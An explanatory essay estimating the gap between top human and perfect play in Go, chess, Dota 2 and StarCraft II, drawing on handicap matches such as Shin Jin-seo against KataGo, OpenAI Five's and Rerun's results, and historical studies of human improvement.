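Before strong programs existed, Go professionals liked to guess how many stones they would need against God, meaning a perfect player. Posters in xela (2026), *Code Name*, recall claims that three or four would be enough. According to one poster, Go Seigen, among the greatest players of the twentieth century, thought the result would be uncertain with two stones, was quite sure he would win with three, and would bet his life on winning with four. The posters were quoting from memory, so the wording may not be exact.

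The first serious test of a two-stone handicap came from FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that after an upgrade on 10 January 2018, FineArt gave professionals two stones in 34 games and won 30 of them. On 17 January it gave two stones to Ke Jie, whom AlphaGo had defeated the year before, and won in only 77 moves.

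Winning 30 of 34 games corresponds to an Elo lead of about 350 points, even with the two-stone handicap. At 430 points per move, the professionals would have needed most of another stone to make the games even, and probably more, since a stone is worth less at their level. This suggests that a fair handicap would be three stones or slightly more.

However, Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Frank Lantz in an interview that professionals play FineArt casually online, with one minute per move. He estimated that FineArt usually wins around 90% of games when giving two stones, or a little less against the very best players. A professional with several hours to think and money at stake should do better.

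Another Chinese program, Golaxy, gave a much smaller handicap. *Golaxy Brief Introduction*, from the program's developers, reports that by April 2018 Golaxy had won 28 of 30 games against professionals, playing White without komi. That gave the professionals a head start of only about 7 points, so the score shows that they were well over 7 points weaker, but not how large the full gap was.

In 2024 a professional named Nakane played handicap games against KataGo. Those games led xela to expect that an event planned for April 2026 would start at three or four stones. The organizers intended to change the handicap after every game, which would find the handicap that gives both sides an equal chance of winning sooner than a series at a fixed handicap would.

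Most professionals seem to need at least that much. In 박's *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*, an official of the Korea Baduk Association said that professionals other than Shin Jin-seo couldn't hold out against KataGo even with three stones, and sometimes lost with four.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin, a South Korean who is the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, taking a two-stone handicap in each. KataGo received half a point of komi. Shin earned 50 million won (about $34,000) per game and another 50 million for each win, and two wins would also earn him a car.

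Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*, KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, in a system built by the Go platform Tygem. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

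The Korea Times reports that many experts thought one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts suggested he might need even six stones. In practice, Shin seemed to need between two and three. He told reporters that before the match offer he had never lost to the AI with three stones and never won with two, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*. Once he began preparing seriously, he started winning with two as well. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he put his chances at under 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60–70% if he could reach the endgame.

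| Game | Moves | Result for Shin | Points lost from an 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17 July) | 245 | Resigned, about 28.8 points behind | 47.3 |
| 2 (19 July) | 290 | Won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 3 (21 July) | 221 | Won by 11.5 points | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin told Son, a reporter for Korea JoongAng Daily, that the move may have lost KataGo about a point but made a month of preparation useless. Morse thinks Shin then played too defensively, and later too aggressively to compensate. At move 103, Shin tried to split two White groups, and KataGo became the estimated favorite for the first time. He soon lost five stones and later resigned with almost two hours left on his clock.

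In the second game, both sides followed a complicated opening sequence of more than 50 moves in one corner. Shin had memorized the sequence, which would be extremely hard to work out during play, and it settled about a quarter of the board with his lead intact. In the middle game he broke his own rule against fighting and cut a large White group in two. He told Korea JoongAng Daily that he wouldn't have tried the cut if he had been short of time. His estimated winning chances dropped to 89% at one point, but he won.

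The third game had no large fight. The commentator Park Jung-sang, quoted in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, said Shin accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple. Over about 110 moves, Shin lost 7 points relative to KataGo, an average of 0.06 points per move.

By Morse's reasoning, a net loss of 7 points implies that an even game would be close if Shin took Black and gave no komi. Morse doesn't believe this, and the other two games are a good reason not to. The three losses have an average of about 23 points and a median of 14. The average is inflated because a player who has fallen behind takes risks that usually make the loss bigger. The value of two stones lies between the median and the average, so two stones is a reasonable estimate of the even handicap under these conditions.

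Three games are too few, however, to show whether Shin was a slight underdog or a clear favorite. If his true chance of winning each game were only 25%, he would still win at least two of three about 16% of the time. If it were 10%, as for an ordinary professional against FineArt, he would do so only about 3% of the time. The match is therefore decent evidence that Shin, with hours to think, does better than professionals did in fast online games.

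Shin was also cautious, telling The Korea Times that he still couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. But Edaily's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as wanting to try a less favorable start next time. Morse has heard that the sponsors hope to hold a match every year, and that the next one may keep the two stones but give KataGo a stronger setup.

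### Safe play and handicap training

A two-stone match measures how well a human protects a lead of 18 points, which isn't the same as playing well from an even start. A player who is ahead can give up a point or two to simplify the position. After the third game, Shin said in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* that he had won by protecting his lead, but that this would hardly work in an even game. There he would have to go back to fighting, where he rates his chances lowest.

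Tests between engines suggest that safe play can matter a great deal. Vargo had a weak KataGo take handicap stones against a KataGo with a much larger search. The weak side was limited to 35 simulated lines of play per move, which made it roughly as strong as an early version of another engine that had reached professional level. Vargo then repeated the games with the weak side using a style that KataGo had learned for facing stronger opponents.

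| Strong side's search per move | Stones | Weak side's wins, ordinary style | Weak side's wins, cautious style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3 | 11 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| 8,000 | 5 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 8,000 | 3 | not tested | 6 of 10 |

Against the 8,000-search version, the weaker side needed more than five stones when it played in its ordinary style and fewer than three when it played cautiously. The samples are small, and two of the last ten games were decided by half a point, but a two-stone difference is as large as Shin's whole handicap. Forecasts that Shin would need six stones may have relied on games in which the weaker side played too ambitiously.

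The stronger side also needs special skills, because it has to win from a lost position. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, trained the program for this by having it play itself with unequal amounts of search. The side with more search learned to steer toward positions where its opponent would make mistakes, while the weaker side learned to keep the game simple.

Wu, writing as lightvector, reported in *Strength as error distribution* that this training raised KataGo's rating by about 250 Elo points in handicap games against test opponents but barely changed its strength in even games. At 430 points per move, that gain equals a little over half a stone. He estimated that if only one of two engines had such training, the result of a three-stone match could shift by 400 to 700 points, depending on which one had it.

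According to Morse, KataGo played Shin with its handicap mode off. He thinks the mode would have made the fight in the second game harder for Shin and might have won it. Even with the mode on, KataGo would have looked for positions that are hard for a copy of itself that searches less. A human finds different things hard, and may have memorized sequences that the copy would have to work out.

Handicap matches make the human look closer to the engine than even games would, because the human plays safely and the engine has not been trained for handicap games.

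### Leela Chess Zero without a knight

Chess handicaps are cruder than those in Go. The stronger player starts without a piece, and chess has nothing like komi for fine adjustments. A knight, for example, is usually counted as worth three pawns.

VnExpress describes three matches in which Leela Chess Zero, an engine rated above 3600, played grandmasters without one of its knights:

| Opponent | Leela's version | Thinking time | Leela's score | Elo difference for Leela |
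|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Ordinary | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 | −147 |
| Awonder Liang | Specialized for odds | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 | +130 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Specialized for odds | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | 3.5–4.5 | −44 |

Leela clearly lost the first match. Its developers then switched to a version made for playing with a piece missing, which clearly won the second. The opponents were different, so the 277-point swing can't be attributed entirely to the change of version, but the improvement is consistent with Wu's results in Go. Several other grandmasters also played the specialized version at blitz and couldn't win.

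Benjamin played slower games, which helped only him because Leela moved instantly throughout. He won the match despite being 60 years old and rated 2473, far below the world's best. He won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which engines have long handled badly. He then drew two, missing a win in one, and lost the fifth after overlooking a move. In the last three he played safely and drew, twice repeating moves while ahead in material.

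Leela, playing without a knight, scored 3.5 out of 8 against a player rated 2473, which implies a rating of about 2430 at those odds. A player rated 2850 would be expected to score about 92% against it. Eight games are too few for a precise estimate, but the best humans almost certainly need less than a knight against Leela in slow chess, though they might need a full knight at blitz.

The result is harder to interpret than a Go handicap. A knight handicap doesn't convert into a fixed number of rating points, because its value depends on who is playing and how fast. The matches also measure Leela's ability to cause mistakes at least as much as its accuracy.

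### KataGo's distance from perfect play

The Shin match measures the gap between the best human and KataGo, to which we must add the gap between KataGo and perfect play. KataGo lost to an exact solver in endgame puzzles, so it does make mistakes. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler sign of this in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*. When engines like KataGo play themselves, Black wins some games and White wins others, but with perfect play and a komi that rules out ties, the same color would win every time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo by exploiting its blind spots, even though human amateurs easily beat those opponents. Morse says Shin's wins did not involve this kind of weakness.

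Morse is confident that KataGo is within one full move of perfect play, or about 14 points. He would be surprised if a perfect player with no special knowledge of KataGo's weaknesses gained more than komi, about 7 or 8 points, over a game. He reasons that top engines can barely beat each other and that most of their errors seem to lose a fraction of a point. But engines trained in similar ways may share mistakes, an objection that also applies to draw rates in chess.

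In 2020 a forum poster called moha got a much larger figure, in four steps:

1. Changing komi by 2 points changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning by about 12.5 percentage points.
2. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the total KataGo loses through errors varies from game to game with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points.
3. If the errors are independent and follow an exponential distribution (many small ones and a few large ones), the average total over 150 moves is √150, or about 12, times that standard deviation.
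4. The average loss is therefore about 54 points per game, or roughly 3.8 stones.

Another poster had estimated about 3.5 stones by a different method. moha warned against taking the result too seriously, and the third step does depend heavily on its assumptions. If only a quarter of KataGo's moves lose points, and the errors on those moves follow the same distribution, the same variation between games implies an average loss of only about 21 points. The calculation also applied to a 2020 version that examined a few hundred positions per move, whereas the KataGo that played Shin could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds.

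Handicaps in stones can't simply be added together, so it is better to add the two distances in points. Shin's handicap was worth about 18 points, and Morse's figures for KataGo add another 7–14, for a total of 25–32. A three-stone handicap is worth 31–35 points. So the strongest human, with several hours to think, would probably need about three stones against a perfect player that doesn't set traps for humans. The guess attributed to Go Seigen was about right, although today's players are stronger than those of his time.

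The estimated gap between Shin and KataGo is probably right to within a stone, because he won more games than he lost with two stones and reported never losing with three in his early practice. The gap beyond KataGo is much less certain. If moha's 54 points still applied, the total would be 72 points, or between five and six stones. A perfect player that also knew how to confuse humans could give an even larger handicap, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much larger.

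## Dota 2 and StarCraft II

No engine can reliably score a human's decisions in Dota 2. OpenAI Five came closest, because it estimated its chance of winning throughout a match. Berner and colleagues used these estimates to choose heroes before play began. Seventeen heroes can form two teams of five in 4,900,896 ways, few enough to evaluate every one and then work backward through the order of picks. In the first game against OG, the humans' first pick raised the program's estimate of its chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%, an error of 12.3 percentage points if picks are scored the way a chess engine scores moves.

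But the program learned these estimates from games in which it played both sides. It gave a low value to the hero Earthshaker, which it played badly because it had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities. A human team that picks Earthshaker and plays it well hasn't made a mistake, even if the program rates that choice poorly. That leaves match results, which can only set a minimum for the size of the gap.

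### Adding up rating steps

If program A beats the best humans and program B beats A, then humans should be at least as far from perfect play as they are from B. Suppose A wins 75% of its games against the best humans, a lead of 191 Elo points, and B wins 75% against A. The two leads add up to 382 points, so B should win about 90% of its games against the humans. This estimate doesn't require humans to play B, which helps because programs can play each other thousands of times, while a professional team may agree to only two or three games. Adding a stronger program C would raise the total, but however many programs are added, the total doesn't show how far away perfect play is.

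Adding rating differences fails when strategies beat one another in a circle. Suppose the humans would win 75% of their games against B. Adding the differences around the circle would then put the humans 573 points above themselves, so no set of ratings can describe the three players. Such circles occur in Go, for example, where programs that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs.

OpenAI used a long chain of this kind to track its program's progress. Its rating system, TrueSkill, works much like Elo, and a difference of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. Random play rated 0, a hand-written bot that could beat beginners rated about 105, and the version that beat OG rated 254. That version was therefore about 31 steps of 8.3 points above random play, or roughly 7,400 Elo points.

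That total relies heavily on addition, because each new version mostly played opponents close to its own strength. Every version also had to play on the newest release of Dota 2, which had items and heroes that older versions had never trained with. This made the newer versions look stronger.

### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, and five copies of it each controlled one hero. Every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, each copy received about 16,000 values describing what its team could see, then chose an action.

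It is hard to tell from a win or loss after 45 minutes which of 20,000 decisions mattered. OpenAI therefore also rewarded the program for actions that human players generally consider good, such as collecting gold and destroying buildings, and penalized it when a hero died. It subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so the two teams couldn't both gain at once. Early in training, each hero received mostly its own rewards, which made it easier to learn how to fight. By the end, the team shared rewards equally.

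A program trained by self-play can also miss useful strategies, because it may never retry something that failed early on. Roshan, a powerful monster in Dota 2, killed the heroes of early versions, which learned to avoid it. OpenAI then randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so that it was sometimes weak enough for the heroes to kill.

Fixed rules, not the network, determined which items the program bought, which abilities it improved and how it used the courier that delivers items. Berner and colleagues thought the program could have become stronger if it had learned to make these decisions itself.

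### From one hero to the world champions

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot, shown in 2017, played a one-on-one version of the game. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) that it was undefeated in official matches. But once the public could play it, amateurs found several reliable ways to win, including unusual items and "creep pulling", which means luring away the computer-controlled soldiers that march toward each base. This was another circle, in which the bot beat professionals, professionals would normally beat those amateurs, and the amateurs beat the bot.

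The five-hero program needed far more training than the one-on-one bot. OpenAI estimated that the one-on-one bot took 8 petaflop/s-days of computing, the June 2018 team version 40 and the August 2018 version 190, as quoted by the pseudonymous writer gwern in *OpenAI Five Benchmark*. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, kept up for a day. By the OG match, the figure was about 770.

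| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

All five losses lasted more than 35 minutes. According to Berner and colleagues, the program at first tended to force large early fights, which could win a game in under 20 minutes but left it no way to recover if it fell behind. In August 2018, gwern suspected that the training method made very long-range planning hard to learn, and noted that many viewers had seen the bots play aimlessly in the middle and late parts of the third game against the commentators. During training, OpenAI extended the period over which future rewards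 counted, from one minute to 14 minutes. Later versions gathered resources when they were behind instead of forcing fights.

The games in the table followed restricted rules, which changed over time. By the OG match, teams could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI had also removed three items and a power-up that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have taken extra engineering.

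The two wins over OG are weak evidence of how large the program's lead was. A program 220 points weaker than OG would win 22% of its games against them, and would still win two in a row about 5% of the time. The twelve straight wins against professional teams from October onward are better evidence. A program with a 78% chance of winning each game would win all twelve about 5% of the time, so the real program's lead over those teams was probably at least 220 points. The teams weren't equally strong, though, and some of the games used lineups that neither side had picked.

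OG had won the 2018 world championship but was no longer clearly the best team. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who wrote about the match just after it ended, found OG in about 11th place on one ranking site. He didn't think this mattered much, because he expected that with more training the AI could beat the teams ranked above OG.

### Four days of public games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could sign up to play OpenAI Five. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Many opponents gave up early, some right after the heroes were chosen, and OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. By the Elo formula, these win rates correspond to leads of about 890 and 800 points over its opponents. Most of those opponents were not among the best human players, so neither number measures the program's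 lead over the best humans.

The 42 losses are more informative. Ngo had predicted in 2018 that if OpenAI released the program to the public, someone would find a strange strategy that beat it, and Irpan expected the same shortly before the public games. Twenty-nine teams did beat it, some more than once. This was far less severe than the one-on-one bot's collapse, but players had only four days to find a weakness and practice exploiting it.

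In an interview that Irpan quotes, OG's captain, N0tail, said that his team would surely win at least one of five more games against the program and would win very reliably if it could play 50. He thought the program had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, which is what each team can see of the map. One win in five would put OG about 240 Elo points behind the program. Reliable wins after 50 games would put OG ahead, even though the program would be no weaker.

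### Rerun

After the public games, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch. During the first run, the researchers had changed the game version, the network and the training settings many times, carrying the trained network over each time instead of restarting. To measure how much time and computing this had saved, they used the final version of all three from the start of Rerun's training.

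In about two months, with a fifth of the computing, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. That version had trained for nine days longer than the one that beat OG. A 98% win rate corresponds to

D = 400 × log10(0.98/0.02) ≈ 676

so Rerun was at least 676 points stronger.

If OG was exactly as good as OpenAI Five, it should have won about one game in 50 against Rerun. If OG would have won one game in five against OpenAI Five, it should have won only about one in 197 against Rerun. Adding the 220 points from the twelve professional games to the 676 points gives a gap of roughly 900 points between professional teams and Rerun.

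Rerun was much stronger than the program that beat OG, a champion team. If Rerun's lead over that program can be added to the program's lead over OG, the minimum gap between human and perfect play is much larger than the OG match alone showed. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI, having shown what it wanted to show, stopped the training, so even stronger play was possible.

Other accidents also suggest that the program fell short of perfect play. While debugging, a member of the team replaced 128 of the original network's learned numbers with zeros, and the altered program won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, a gain of about 35 rating points. Rerun also had trouble during training with an item called Divine Rapier, which drops to the ground when its owner dies and can then be picked up by enemies. Rerun's rating fell as it began using the item, and training went better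 once OpenAI stopped it from buying any. A perfect player wouldn't need this restriction, because it wouldn't buy the item when doing so was a mistake.

There is some reason to trust Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five as a measure of its strength. Rerun practiced against itself and its own earlier versions, not against OpenAI Five, so it hadn't learned a trick specific to that opponent. But both programs came from the same code and the same rewards, so they may have had the same weaknesses. If OG had learned to exploit the way OpenAI Five handled vision, the same plan might have worked against Rerun. Games between Rerun and humans would have been the obvious way to check, but Berner and colleagues report none.

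### Execution and strategy

A program can beat humans at Dota 2 by making better decisions or by carrying out ordinary decisions faster and more accurately. Only the first advantage comes from mistakes that humans could in principle correct.

Reaction time was the most visible issue. In the 2018 games, one viewer in gwern's discussion thread complained that the bots disabled enemies before a trained human could have noticed them. Irpan thought the reactions in the OG match looked more believable, like those of a player with very good mechanics. Berner and colleagues give the program's reaction time as 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Humans need about 250 milliseconds to react even to a simple signal, and probably longer in a match, where they also have to decide what to do. The program therefore had an average advantage of at least 33 milliseconds. It also never got tired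 or looked at the wrong part of the map.

In 2018, Ngo thought the program had a major advantage in precision because it could time its actions to the exact frame. The final version had less of this advantage than he expected. It could choose among four frames for each action, but it never learned to choose well and did better by always acting on the first. When it aimed at a place on the map, it had to pick from a grid of 81 points around a unit. But it never misclicked when it targeted a unit.

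The program's access to information probably helped it more. A human has to move the camera and click on units to check their health or items, while the program received all of this at every step. OpenAI tried to include only information that a human could find, and left out a few things that humans can see. Berner and colleagues didn't think the difference significantly biased the comparison, but they report no test of this.

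The five copies also coordinated without speech, more like one player controlling five heroes than five people talking over headsets. Ngo compared their shared view to giving each professional a split screen of everything their teammates can see, which a human would struggle to use. The copies had identical networks, so each was likely to interpret a situation as the others did. The final design also passed a small part of each copy's processed information to the others.

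Some of the program's choices do look like strategy. It moved heroes around the map more than humans do, and it used items and powerful abilities that humans tend to save. It also bought back dead heroes early, paying gold to revive them instead of waiting. Irpan thought professionals might have overlooked the value of early buybacks, or the bot might just be playing oddly and winning anyway. Ngo noted that the 2018 version had taught itself a way of switching lanes (the paths between the two bases) that humans took years to develop and professionals had only recently adopted.

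Other choices are harder to classify. The program attacked with badly wounded heroes when humans would retreat, and it seemed to estimate these risks very well. But a human without exact health figures for every unit might be right to retreat.

Ngo suggested that OpenAI Five's success might mean Dota 2 was easier than people had thought. A player who controlled individual fights well enough might need only a few dozen strategic patterns, and professionals' elaborate efforts to outguess each other might be unnecessary. If so, OpenAI Five could have beaten OG even though its strategy was worse.

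Rerun helps to separate the two explanations because it had the same reaction time and received the same kind of information as OpenAI Five. Its 676-point lead over OpenAI Five must therefore come from better use of the same abilities. Some of that lead could come from finer control in fights, which humans couldn't copy. If OG was already the better strategist, another part may come from Rerun learning things OG already knew. OpenAI Five's decisions could therefore have been much better, but the lead doesn't tell us how much OG could have improved in the same ways.

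### AlphaStar's action limits

Execution is a bigger problem in StarCraft II than in Dota 2 because each player commands a whole army instead of one hero. The player's speed determines how many units can do something useful at once. According to Ngo, top professionals average 150 to 300 actions per minute.

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from DeepMind, reached professional level in 2019. Unlike OpenAI Five, it learned partly from records of human games. It then trained in a league of programs, some of which were trained to beat particular others. This directly guards against circles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first, because a strategy that beats most opponents but loses badly to one kind will keep meeting that kind.

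In their 2019 *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. With only a limit per minute, a program could do little for most of the minute and then use hundreds of actions in a few seconds of fighting, which no human can do. Even with the same number of actions, AlphaStar could do more than a human. Humans waste many clicks, and one AlphaStar action could combine choosing units, giving an order and picking a target, which a human does separately.

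Stalkers, a type of ranged unit, may therefore be worth more to a program than to a human. Irpan mentioned AlphaStar's success with them as a possible discovery, but noted they seemed to need extremely precise control.

AlphaStar also doesn't provide a minimum for the gap between human and perfect play in StarCraft II. The *Nature* paper placed it above 99.8% of ranked players, but the best professionals could still be stronger. A chain of rating steps has to start with a program that beats the best humans. If a later program beat AlphaStar 98% of the time, that would show that AlphaStar was far from perfect, but it would not establish whether the best humans were too.

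### The Grok 5 challenge

OpenAI planned no more public Dota 2 events after April 2019, and the most prominent plan for a new match is in League of Legends, a similar five-against-five game. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a general AI model from his company xAI, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted, and that a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes the game, offered to discuss the proposal.

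GameRevolution quotes two conditions Musk set for Grok. It could see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with no better than normal human eyesight, and it couldn't react or click faster than a human. With the camera, Grok wouldn't have the direct access to game data that OpenAI Five had. But the conditions don't cover how accurately Grok could click or how five copies of it could communicate, so it might still have an advantage in both.

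Faker (Lee Sang-hyeok), T1's best-known player, also wanted strict limits. In NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*, he says that the match would be meaningless if the AI could dodge every attack instantly, and that reaction speeds should be equal so that judgment decides it. He was speaking on a television program with Lee Sedol, the Go professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. Lee Sedol warned that Faker would be in great danger without such limits. But he also thought video games held more uncertainty for an AI than Go did, according to OhmyNews' *인간과 인공지능의 두 번째 대결이 임박했다*, which dates the broadcast to 8 April 2026.

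No report of the match had appeared by early December 2026. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date for Grok 5, but the model is late. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported in April 2026 that the match still had no date. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Musk said on 10 November that Grok 5 should surpass a rival model within "2 or 3 months", so a match before the end of the year looks unlikely.

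A win for Grok under these conditions would be better evidence of human strategic error than OpenAI Five's wins were. A loss would be weak evidence about how far human play is from perfect, because Grok might have lost by misreading the screen.

### The full game of Dota 2

With all 117 heroes, there are about 2 × 10^16 ways to pick two teams, over four billion times as many as with 17. OpenAI's method of evaluating every lineup in advance would no longer work, and Irpan pointed out that a program would have to learn how to choose heroes instead.

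Playing the extra heroes may be less of an obstacle. Berner and colleagues found that early training was only about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. They suggested that a program trained with 80 could reach a similar level with about 20% more training, though the slowdown might grow later on. The restriction to 17 heroes therefore doesn't show that humans would still have beaten machines in the full game.

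The restricted version of Dota 2 makes it hard to estimate how far human play is from perfect. Professionals practice the full game, so the restrictions took away heroes and items they knew how to use, and their play may have been further from perfect than usual. The full game is more familiar to them, but it also has far more combinations to misjudge. The size of each effect is unknown, and the game has changed many times since 2019.

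If perfect play means the best that a program with OpenAI Five's speed, information and coordination could do, it is reasonable to estimate that the best human teams were at least 700 points below it in the restricted game of 2019. The gap could easily be much larger, since no result suggests that Rerun was near perfect play. If perfect play means the best that five people could do with human hands and eyes, the gap is smaller, but nobody has measured by how much.

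## How study and balance patches change the gap

Dota 2's developers change the game before anyone can finish studying it. The rules of chess and Go have been stable for generations, so their game records show how much of the gap between human and perfect play study can close when the rules stay the same.

### A century and a half of chess

Regan's intrinsic ratings are based on a player's moves instead of results, so they can cover players who died before chess ratings existed. Regan rated matches and tournaments back to the 1850s. His tests suggested that his original error margins were too narrow, so the ranges below use the wider margins he proposed and should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

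| Event | Rating | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anderssen–Morphy match, 1858 | 2121 | 1816–2426 |
| World championship, 1886 | 2338 | 2154–2523 |
| St. Petersburg, 1896 | 2390 | 2323–2458 |
| St. Petersburg finals, 1914 | 2575 | 2517–2633 |
| World championship, 1927 | 2770 | 2678–2861 |
| AVRO tournament, 1938 | 2605 | 2547–2663 |
| Curaçao, 1962 | 2538 | 2476–2600 |
| World championship, 1972 | 2646 | 2505–2787 |
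| World championship, 2010 | 2720 | 2571–2869 |
| Wijk aan Zee, 2012 | 2723 | 2664–2782 |

The rating rose by 599 points between the 1858 match and the 2010 match, or about 39 points per decade. Combining the two error margins gives a range of 17 to 62 points per decade.

Averages over many matches are steadier. The eleven title matches Regan lists from 1858 to 1896 average 2234, and the eleven from 1907 to 1937 average 2568. Regan himself gives an average of 2742 for the matches since 1972. Measured between the midpoints of these periods, the average rose by about 74 points per decade from the first period to the second, and by about 25 per decade from the second to the third. The error margins are too small to explain this slowdown.

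The best individual performances rose less. Emanuel Lasker's rating was 2869 for his 1907 match, Bobby Fischer's was 2921 for his 1971 matches and Vladimir Kramnik's was 2969 for his 2000 match. The uncertainty ranges of all three ratings overlap. Choosing the highest ratings also favors lucky performances, so these figures don't show that Lasker was nearly as good as Kramnik.

The margins leave out some of the uncertainty. Regan's 2012 figure for the 1948 championship tournament in The Hague is 2510, with a range of 2417 to 2602, but a year earlier Regan and colleagues had published 2639 for it. The type of game also affects the ratings. In the long title match that began in 1984, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov together rated 2588 over the first nine games and 3002 over games 10 to 29, nearly all of which were draws. Regan and colleagues also thought the model might favor positional players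 over tactical ones, which would underrate the attacking players of the 1850s.

Even so, the rise is probably real. Players with the same official rating made errors of similar size in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s, so the rating scale seems to have held steady while more people reached high ratings. Karpov led the world in 1981 with a rating of 2695, and thirty years later 45 players were rated 2700 or more. Regan and colleagues compare the trend to sporting records and suggest similar causes, namely better health and enough wealth for more people to take up the game.

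If perfect play is worth 3,600 to 4,000 points, title contenders were about 1,370 to 1,770 points short of it around 1880 and 860 to 1,260 points short around 1990. So 110 years of study closed roughly a third of the gap.

### What Go professionals had missed

In Go, professionals' opening moves hardly improved for most of the period anyone has measured. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo picked its own move in the same position, and the study compared the two moves' chances of winning. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the human's 49%, the human gave up 3 percentage points and scored 97 out of 100.

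Shin and colleagues adjusted for which players were active and found that the scores stayed nearly flat from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The first ten moves may have improved slightly in the 1980s and then worsened again. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals might have found better openings and dropped them without realizing they were better.

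An ordinary move lost about 0.6 percentage points less after the programs arrived. The improvement was larger, about 1.1 points, for the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in the collection. These new moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves, but afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse. They also came earlier in the game, as players abandoned traditional sequences.

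Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points of winning chance per game. The forum poster moha estimates that two points of komi shift KataGo's winning chance by 12.5 percentage points. At that rate, the gain is worth about 3 points on the board, or a fifth of a stone. The conversion is rough, since winning chances don't add exactly and the two estimates come from different KataGo setups.

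In 2015, professionals' openings were at least as far from perfect as the amount they have since improved by learning from the programs. The real distance must have been greater, because even Shin Jin-seo, who has trained with these programs for years, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo in 2026.

One might suspect that professionals had simply memorized the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

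- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every earlier sequence, so memorized lines were of little use, but the improvement continued up to move 50.
- They looked at replies made just after an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred line. Those improved as well.

The first test is the weakest. If players memorized the right moves in positions where they used to make large mistakes, those positions would drop out of the sample and the average of the rest would rise, even if nobody's judgment had improved. The test on later moves doesn't have this problem.

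A harder objection is that KataGo can't detect mistakes that professionals have learned from it or from similar programs. This would make the improvement look larger than it is, but it seems unlikely to explain most of such a sudden jump, given how much stronger the programs are than professionals.

### What AlphaZero kept and what it added

Chess players had done better with their openings. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, found each of the 12 most popular human openings and played them often in training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that it also came to value the pieces much as textbooks do.

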